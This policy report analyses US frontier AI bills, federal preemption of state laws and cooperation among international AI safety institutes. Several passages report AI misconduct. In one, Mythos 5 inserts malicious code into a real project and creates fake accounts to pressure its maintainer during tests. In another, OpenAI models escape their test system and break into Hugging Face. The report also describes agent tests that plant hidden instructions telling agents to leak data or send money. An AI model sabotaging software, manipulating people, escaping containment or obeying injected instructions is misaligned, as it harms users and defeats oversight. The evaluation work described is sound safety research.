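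Members have published results from three joint tests. The United States, Britain and Singapore led the first, a pilot, in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, covered languages and cybersecurity. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which tested two models on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. In some, the agent was asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, it had an innocent job, but a file it had to read contained a hidden instruction to send someone private data or money. The rest were innocent jobs with a trap, such as posting a batch of tweets when one of them contained a password.

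The agents passed about 40% of the English tasks. One model's best pass rate in any language was about 57% and the other's was about 35%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Some failures involved no harmful behavior, because refusing a harmless task also counted as a failure. Two other models graded the agents and disagreed with human graders on about 23% and 28% of tasks, usually because they were too lenient.

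Britain led the cybersecurity part. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office each ran two open models on the same public benchmarks while varying the settings. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process made almost no difference. But faults in the test computers affected 13% to 40% of the tasks that the agents failed, so the scores may have been too low.

The models were also much weaker than current ones. In UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), two OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest simulated network, so a limit that hardly mattered in 2025 could matter a great deal now.

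The United States did not take part in the third test. The results came out about six weeks after Lutnick re-established the office as CAISI, so the reorganization may explain the US absence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later joint test by the network. Singapore and South Korea have since run a smaller joint test on 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026).

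Adan and colleagues also recorded what each member did. In all three exercises, the institutes that led the work ran the models and built the tools for analyzing the results. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third test and Canada analyzed results in two languages, but there is no record of either running a model. If Congress wants American methods to shape these tests, it will have to pay for enough staff to lead one, not just require the US institute to "participate."

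### Britain and the European Union

The American and British institutes signed an agreement in April 2024 to test models together, share access to them and exchange staff, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. They have since done much of this, including testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Kimi K3 together. Some companies work with both institutes. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes parallel agreements with the two, and the British agreement also covers how chatbots behave with users in sensitive situations.

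The partnership ran into trouble in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute. Anthropic had never skipped that step before, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Two weeks later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. An unnamed official quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) said this was "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

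On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. Reuters' account, published in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), includes no confirmation from Trump or the two companies. The British institute published its results on the new OpenAI models on December 1, so it has access again, though it may have received those models only after their release.

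CAISI seems to have had no part in the request. An agreement between two testing offices offers little protection when a third office can easily override it. Britain has meanwhile been strengthening ties with other allies. It signed a memorandum with Australia in May (UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*) and renewed its partnership with Canada two days after the Telegraph's report (Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026)).

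The EU's AI Office differs from the other partners because it is a regulator. Under the AI Act, it supervises developers of general-purpose models, who have stricter duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the American bills. Since August 2026, the Office has been able to demand information and evaluate models itself. The European Commission, of which it is part, can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and order a model off the European market.

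The AI Office also does technical work, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes its role in the cybersecurity tests. But a company that willingly shows CAISI a weakness may not want the AI Office to learn of it. The firewall in the House CAISI bill stops American regulators from using companies' information, but it does not cover foreign regulators. Congress should add a rule that CAISI may pass such information to a foreign regulator only with the company's consent or under an agreement that limits how the regulator uses it.

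### Four levels of cooperation

| Level | What has happened so far | What a US statute would need |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms and test methods | Network guidance, July 2026 | A duty to take part, and money for it |
| Joint testing | Three network exercises and several British-American tests | Authority to sign agreements and exchange staff |
| Exchange of confidential results | British-American tests of unreleased models, with the developers' consent | Permission to share trade secrets and classified findings, and a common report format |
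| Mutual recognition | Nothing yet | Power to accept an allied test, and to stop accepting it |

The bills give the most support to shared methods. The draft Great American AI Act would require CAISI's director to share best practices and build test environments with allies, work with foreign counterparts to make standards and tests compatible, and support American leadership in setting international standards. These duties are useful, but none expressly permits sharing a company's secrets.

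Section 4 of the House text of the FRONTIER Act requires a large developer's risk framework to explain how it incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches". This could bring the network's guidance into American practice without another act of Congress.

But the bill does not define "widely-accepted". Most of the leading American developers signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, but Meta refused. Meta could argue that a code it rejected is not widely accepted, and the EU would be poorly placed to judge. The Under Secretary could settle such arguments by publishing an annual list of accepted methods. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already keeps such a list of technical standards for medical devices.

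Joint testing needs little new law, since the 2024 agreement with Britain was made without a statute authorizing it. A clause authorizing agreements would still help, because officials elsewhere would find it harder to argue that CAISI had exceeded its role. Staff exchanges need more care, because the June directive against Anthropic covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Read literally, it would have barred a British tester on loan to CAISI from using the models. The statute should exempt approved staff of allied institutes from such restrictions.

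The main obstacle to sharing confidential results with allied institutes is the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' secrets unless the law authorizes it. Developers can consent to disclosure, and so far they have. Consent is less dependable for information that companies must hand over, such as the assessments and incident reports under the FRONTIER Act. Section 3 of that bill requires a process for protecting trade secrets but does not mention foreign governments. Congress could copy a 2012 law that lets the FDA share certain trade secrets with foreign governments it has certified as able to protect them.

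Similarly, the EU's AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign "regulatory authorities" under a confidentiality agreement. CAISI has no regulatory power, so it might not qualify. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would qualify, which is a small argument for having a regulator as well as a testing office.

The United States already shares intelligence with Australia, Britain and Canada through the Five Eyes alliance, and the president can approve sharing with others. When classified findings don't reach allies, the reason is partly habit. Usually nobody has written a version they may read. The statute could require one for every serious finding, within 14 days. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should explain their methods openly but withhold dangerous test questions and details of successful jailbreaks, which would be a reasonable rule for the wider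 network.

Institutes also need a common report format, because they can learn very little from another institute's score alone. The report should identify the exact version of the model, whether its safeguards were on, how many attempts it had, which tools it could use, and how often human graders agreed with automated ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposes adding the remaining risks and a date for reviewing the result. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary set formats for developers' and evaluators' reports, so a regulation could be the first step towards a common format.

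Allies would also want to know about emergency orders. The June halt cut off customers in every country, some of whom may have depended on the models to find security flaws. Allied institutes could receive notice on the day of the order, and the Secretary could consult them before making it final. A duty to consult them before the initial order would be a mistake, because the Secretary could not consult ten governments in an afternoon.

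### How long mutual recognition takes

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* suggests starting with shared methods and joint tests, then gradually exploring mutual recognition. The history of drug-factory inspections supports that order. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to recognize each other's inspections but never fully implemented the agreement. In 2012 Congress gave the FDA clear authority to rely on foreign inspectors. The two sides then spent several years examining each other's systems and signed a revised agreement in 2017. It started that November with eight EU countries and covered all 28, including Britain, by July 2019.

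The agreement at first left out vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma. It covers factory inspections, so each side still decides for itself whether to approve a drug. Either side can also still send its own inspectors to the other's factories.

So it took five years to get from a clear law to the first recognized inspections, and seven to cover the whole EU. If Congress passed an AI law in 2027 and recognition took as long, the first recognized tests would come in 2032. AI institutes might be faster because there are only ten of them and many of their staff already know each other. But drug inspectors started with detailed manufacturing rules that both sides had used for decades, while the AI institutes finished their first guidance this summer. Developers can also change a model overnight, much faster than a factory changes.

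### A model tested in London first

Allied institutes can reuse much of each other's work long before formal recognition. Suppose an American developer gives the British institute a new model on June 1, with its safeguards switched off, then improves the safeguards and gives CAISI the same version of the model two weeks later. Working alone, CAISI would need 20 staff-months to test the model, the figure used earlier for an office with 40 technical staff. The split of those staff-months between tasks is invented.

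| Work | CAISI alone | After London's test | What CAISI can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building tests | 6 staff-months | 1 | London's test code, after checking it |
| Measuring capabilities | 6 | 2 | London's results, after rerunning a third of them |
| Attacking safeguards | 5 | 4 | Ideas for attacks, since the safeguards have changed |
| Classified tests and final report | 3 | 3 | Nothing |
| Total | 20 | 10 | |

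If this happened with half of the 24 major models a year, CAISI would save 120 staff-months, the work of ten full-time staff. On IFP's cost model, that is worth about $4.5 million a year, nearly a quarter of what the House bill would authorize.

The saving depends on both institutes testing the same model. The developer could prove this with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. If the developer retrained the model between the two tests, CAISI would have to measure its capabilities again. CAISI would also need the London institute's test settings, because earlier joint tests showed that "small methodological changes can have a large impact" on results.

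CAISI could not reuse British officials' opinion on whether the model is safe enough to release, because they might accept a risk that American law does not, or the reverse. A British test also would not satisfy the main American bills. Warner's bills and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill require testing by American agencies, and the FRONTIER Act requires an assessment by an evaluator with an American license. That evaluator could still use British test results as evidence, and the Under Secretary could say so in the rules for assessments.

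### Objections to sharing

The White House made the September request because it thought the United States should secure its own systems before foreigners see a new model. This concern is fair for a model that finds software flaws, since even a close ally might keep a flaw for its own spies. But the request had no published time limit, and it kept the model from an institute much better funded than CAISI. A statute could give American agencies a short head start, perhaps ten days, and require officials to give written reasons if they ask for more. Britain would have no veto in any case, because its tests are voluntary and a developer can release a model whatever the results.

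More testers also mean more chances of a leak or an accident. In July 2026, during the British institute's cyber tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted and that the institute has since improved its security and monitoring.

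That is a good reason to insist on security standards but a weak reason to avoid foreign testers, since OpenAI's models escaped from OpenAI's own test system in the same month. Institutes can usually test a model on its developer's computers, without a copy of the weights. Agreements should require each institute to report an accident to the others within a day or so.

Mutual recognition could also lower standards. If all ten countries accepted a test done in any one of them, developers would go to the most lenient institute, much as factories in Gujarat chose lenient auditors. The drug agreement offers a way to limit this. Each side examines the other's inspectors first and keeps the right to inspect for itself. The American institute should also rerun a random share of the tests it accepts, and stop recognizing a partner whose results it can't reproduce.

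The objection that the institutes want different things is harder to answer. CAISI concentrates on national security and American competitiveness, the AI Office enforces a law, and Singapore's tests have covered fraud and data leaks in many languages. Institutes with different aims can use the same measurements, but only once they have agreed what to measure. Most of the third joint test concerned harms far below the American bills' threshold for catastrophic risk, so the network may not choose the tests that an American regulator needs most. Kenya had a similar problem. It could add its own fraud tasks, but Singapore's tools scored them, and Kiswahili was among the languages in which the automated graders were least reliable.

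Dividing the work among the institutes would be more realistic than expecting ten governments to agree on priorities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that institutes could specialize, with one studying models' inner workings while another measures how much they help people with biology. The United States could lead on chemical and nuclear risks, where its weapons laboratories give it an advantage, and rely more on Singapore for work on languages.

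### The Manchester Compact

Britain also wants a wider agreement. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). He proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. The compact would call for people to be able to intervene in advanced AI systems, for incident reporting, and for independent safety checks (EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026)). G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on November 27 and 28, 2027 (Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026)).

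The compact would not replace the institute network. The G20 includes China and Russia, which are not in the network, and excludes two of its members, Kenya and Singapore. G20 declarations are not binding, and governments that distrust each other will not exchange test results on unreleased models. They might agree to tell each other about a model that has escaped its developer's control, since such a model could hurt all of them.

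An American law could therefore matter most to the compact on incident reporting. The United States could now sign a promise to share incident reports, but it would depend largely on state laws and voluntary disclosure to get them. The FRONTIER Act would make reporting compulsory. If Congress did that before the summit, and also permitted sharing the reports and set a format that allies could read, the United States could begin exchanging them soon afterwards.

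## Why has Congress not passed a law yet, and what is being traded for one?

Congress has not passed a law mainly because the leading bills combine federal oversight of frontier developers with preemption of the state laws that already regulate them. Many Democrats and some Republicans want the oversight but distrust preemption. The White House and much of the industry want preemption but disagree about how much oversight to accept in return. The FRONTIER Act would preempt state law more narrowly than the draft Great American AI Act, but its preemption has no end date. It would also stop states from regulating some developers that the federal government would not regulate.

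### Why preemption is the price

Republican leaders first sought preemption while offering very little in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a long moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, after Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors asked for its removal. Later that year congressional leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill but dropped the idea.

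President Trump then issued an executive order on December 11, 2025, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law. That takes a court or an act of Congress. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans hold 53 seats, so a preemption bill needs at least seven votes from outside the party. The obvious way to win them is to offer federal safety rules.

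The White House argued in March that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The argument is serious because a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so California's rules on training affect Texans, who have no vote in California. States also can't see the classified evidence that some decisions depend on.

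The patchwork of state laws that preemption is supposed to prevent is still fairly small. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states with frontier AI laws: California, New York and Illinois. All three laws concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California usually gives developers 15 days to report serious incidents, and New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours. A company can comply with both by meeting the shorter deadline. California's SB 53 also allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, which would remove much of the duplication without preemption.

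### What the states would lose

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. The Great American AI Act draft would instead freeze state regulation of model development in general, but only for three years.

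| State rule | FRONTIER Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety frameworks and incident reports, as in the state frontier laws | Blocked, with no end date | Blocked for three years |
| Outside audits for catastrophic risk | Blocked, with no end date | Blocked for three years |
| Disclosure of training data for other reasons, as in California's AB 2013 | Kept | Probably blocked for three years |
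| Rules for businesses that use AI, for example in hiring | Kept | Kept |
| Generally applicable law, such as fraud and negligence | Kept | Kept |

The FRONTIER Act would also leave states free to protect minors and to set rules for their own agencies' use of AI.

The word "new" could let California argue that SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is exempt because it imposes no new obligations. Under the House text, states may not "adopt or enforce" such laws, which suggests that existing laws are covered too. The summary confirms that the sponsors intend this. Still, Congress should name the laws it means to displace, or a court will have to decide which ones are covered.

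A bigger problem is that section 9 protects any company that builds an AI model, while the bill's federal duties apply only to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. If a small developer trained a dangerous model below that threshold, no state could make it report a loss of control, and the FRONTIER Act would not require it to either.

The gap could grow, because the Under Secretary can raise the threshold but not lower it. With a threshold of 10^27 operations, two of the three invented developers described earlier, Alder and Birch, would have no federal duties, and the states still could not regulate them. Congress could fix this by preempting state rules only for developers that the federal rules cover.

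Section 9 also has no delayed start, so it would apply from the day of enactment. Large developers, however, would have a year to publish their first federal risk framework and hire an auditor. During that year, California could not enforce its own framework requirement, and there would be no federal one to replace it. State laws should stay in force until the matching federal duty begins.

The bill might stop a state from requiring a report about a dangerous model but not from banning the model. A ban on release does not fall under disclosure, auditing or incident reporting, the areas where the bill limits state law, and the clause that makes emergency orders the only way to halt a model binds only federal officials. A developer would argue that a state ban conflicts with the federal system as a whole, and might win. But if the sponsors want a single national decision about which models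 are too dangerous to release, the text does not clearly provide for one.

An advantage of the draft's three-year limit is that the states would get their powers back if Congress did nothing, but the audit requirement would expire then too. Under *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), audits could start as late as a year after enactment and would take place twice a year, so a developer might go through only four before the requirement expired. The draft also had a section protecting whistleblowers from retaliation, which the FRONTIER Act lacks.

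### The bills in 2026

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the 269-page draft on June 4. The House Democrats' commission on AI rejected it within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

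Three weeks later the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to approve the bill to codify CAISI. Valerie Foushee, a co-sponsor, also co-chairs the Democratic commission that had rejected the draft. The bill won votes easily because it imposes no duties on developers and leaves out the draft's freeze on state laws. The vote shows that both parties support a federal testing office, but it gives little indication of whether they could agree on a regulator.

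The FRONTIER Act followed on July 23 with three sponsors from each party. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and its records showed no further action by early September. One sponsor, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, had pushed for a committee vote that month. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam also wanted to add language on keeping models contained, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

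In the Senate, Ted Cruz canceled a committee session on AI planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, according to Stan. He was also negotiating with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would override state laws. By September 10, people following the talks thought this was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027, and that the senators might introduce it within a week (Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). They did not, and by the end of the month the talks had stalled.

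On September 29 Senator Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected. Any one senator can block such a request, so the objection is a poor measure of the bill's support. On the same day, six companies signed the White House accord, which gave anyone who preferred to wait a respectable reason to do so.

Since the November elections, members of Congress have made new proposals but passed no law. On November 18, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a bill that would create the board and add safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use. A day later, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

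In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that it would set minimum requirements that states could exceed. The outline therefore doesn't offer limits on state laws in exchange for a federal one, which should please the states but gives companies little reason to support it.

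Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. They released the outline only 45 days before the end of the current Congress, so it looks more like a starting point for negotiations in the next one. Congress could still pass the FRONTIER Act in the time left, perhaps as part of a larger must-pass bill.

### Who supports the trade and who rejects it

OpenAI wants a national law soon. Gold reported that its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Congress in September for "meaningful action over policy perfection". Obernolte and Trahan also want a "uniform national standard", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The best argument for accepting their trade is that the FRONTIER Act offers what no state can. A state cannot use classified tests, and a national system of licensed evaluators would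 be stronger than three states asking for public documents.

Some safety advocates became more supportive when the preemption became narrower. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI audits, had concerns about the June draft but called the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal so far, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. In June, LawAI, a legal think tank, considered the draft the best federal framework yet but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The FRONTIER Act largely meets the first condition, although it has no end date, and its emergency orders partly meet the second.

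Others think the bills are much too weak. Representative Khanna wants a new federal agency, government certification of new models, and criminal penalties for companies. In September Senator Sanders was planning a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. People who expect AI to kill everyone will not consider a yearly audit enough. But these proposals have even less chance of getting 60 votes, and rejecting the FRONTIER Act would leave the federal government with export controls and voluntary promises until something stronger passed.

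State officials object to preemption on the practical ground that they acted and Congress did not. The FRONTIER Act borrows heavily from SB 53, including its casualty and damage thresholds and much of its vocabulary. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. Preemption now would end California's experiment after about a year, before anyone knows which parts work.

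Conservatives who oppose preemption add that Washington should not take power from the states to suit large technology companies. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has made a similar argument, and Maloy wants to leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards. This group is small in Congress but important, because supporters of a preemption bill must replace each Republican vote they lose with a Democratic one.

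Finally, some people want preemption without much regulation in return, or no new law at all. The White House asked in March for a minimally burdensome national standard, and David Sacks treated the accord as settling the matter. Their best argument is that a mistake in a federal law would apply to every American developer at once, while Chinese developers carried on. A bad state law does less damage and is easier to repeal. That is a good reason for caution about federal rules, but it also counts against national preemption, which would remove the chance to compare different states' rules.

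### Is it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or its biggest companies, gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. Sacks applied the term to Dario Amodei's November plan, according to Axios. He had made a similar charge against Anthropic in October 2025, blaming it for state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

He is right that regulation can help big companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that within a week of the EU's privacy law taking effect in 2018, websites were using 15% fewer outside technology vendors for European visitors. The sites were more likely to drop small vendors, so the market became 17% more concentrated, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. These overall changes had faded by the end of the year.

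However, the privacy law applied to companies of almost every size, while the FRONTIER Act would place no duties on startups below its computing threshold. Only companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years would face audits. Small developers would benefit most, because section 9 would free them from state rules without putting them under federal ones.

Mid-sized companies have the most reason to complain. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year for a developer that has just crossed the $1 billion line, and $25 million for Cedar, the largest of the invented developers. The first would pay about 1.5% of its annual AI spending and Cedar about 0.08%, making the burden roughly 18 times heavier for the smaller company. This gives Cedar an advantage, but a 1.5% cost is unlikely to keep a serious competitor out of the market.

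Two other features deserve more suspicion. Developers' risk frameworks must explain how they incorporate "widely-accepted" industry approaches, and the biggest companies have the most influence over what those are. An incumbent could promote expensive practices that it already follows. The Senate talks were also quite private, with frontier companies commenting on the draft before the public could read it, although Gold reports that advocacy groups did too.

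Amodei's plan is harder to judge because the 60-to-90-day wait before a company can use a much stronger model to help build the next one could hurt the leader or protect it, depending on how the law defines "much stronger". If the law compares each new model with the best one in the world, only the leader has to wait and its rivals can catch up. If it compares the model with the company's own previous one, every company has to wait and the leader can keep its lead more easily. Congress should choose the first definition if it is worried about capture.

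Preemption is what the industry most obviously wants from the trade, and a law that canceled state rules without replacing them would greatly benefit large developers. Sacks's charge therefore applies at least as much to the deregulation he favors. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. It endorsed SB 53 in 2025 and got no preemption in return, which would be surprising if it wanted rules only to escape state regulation. But safety advocates reacted so strongly to the section on state laws in Anthropic's own draft bill that the company promised to rewrite it.
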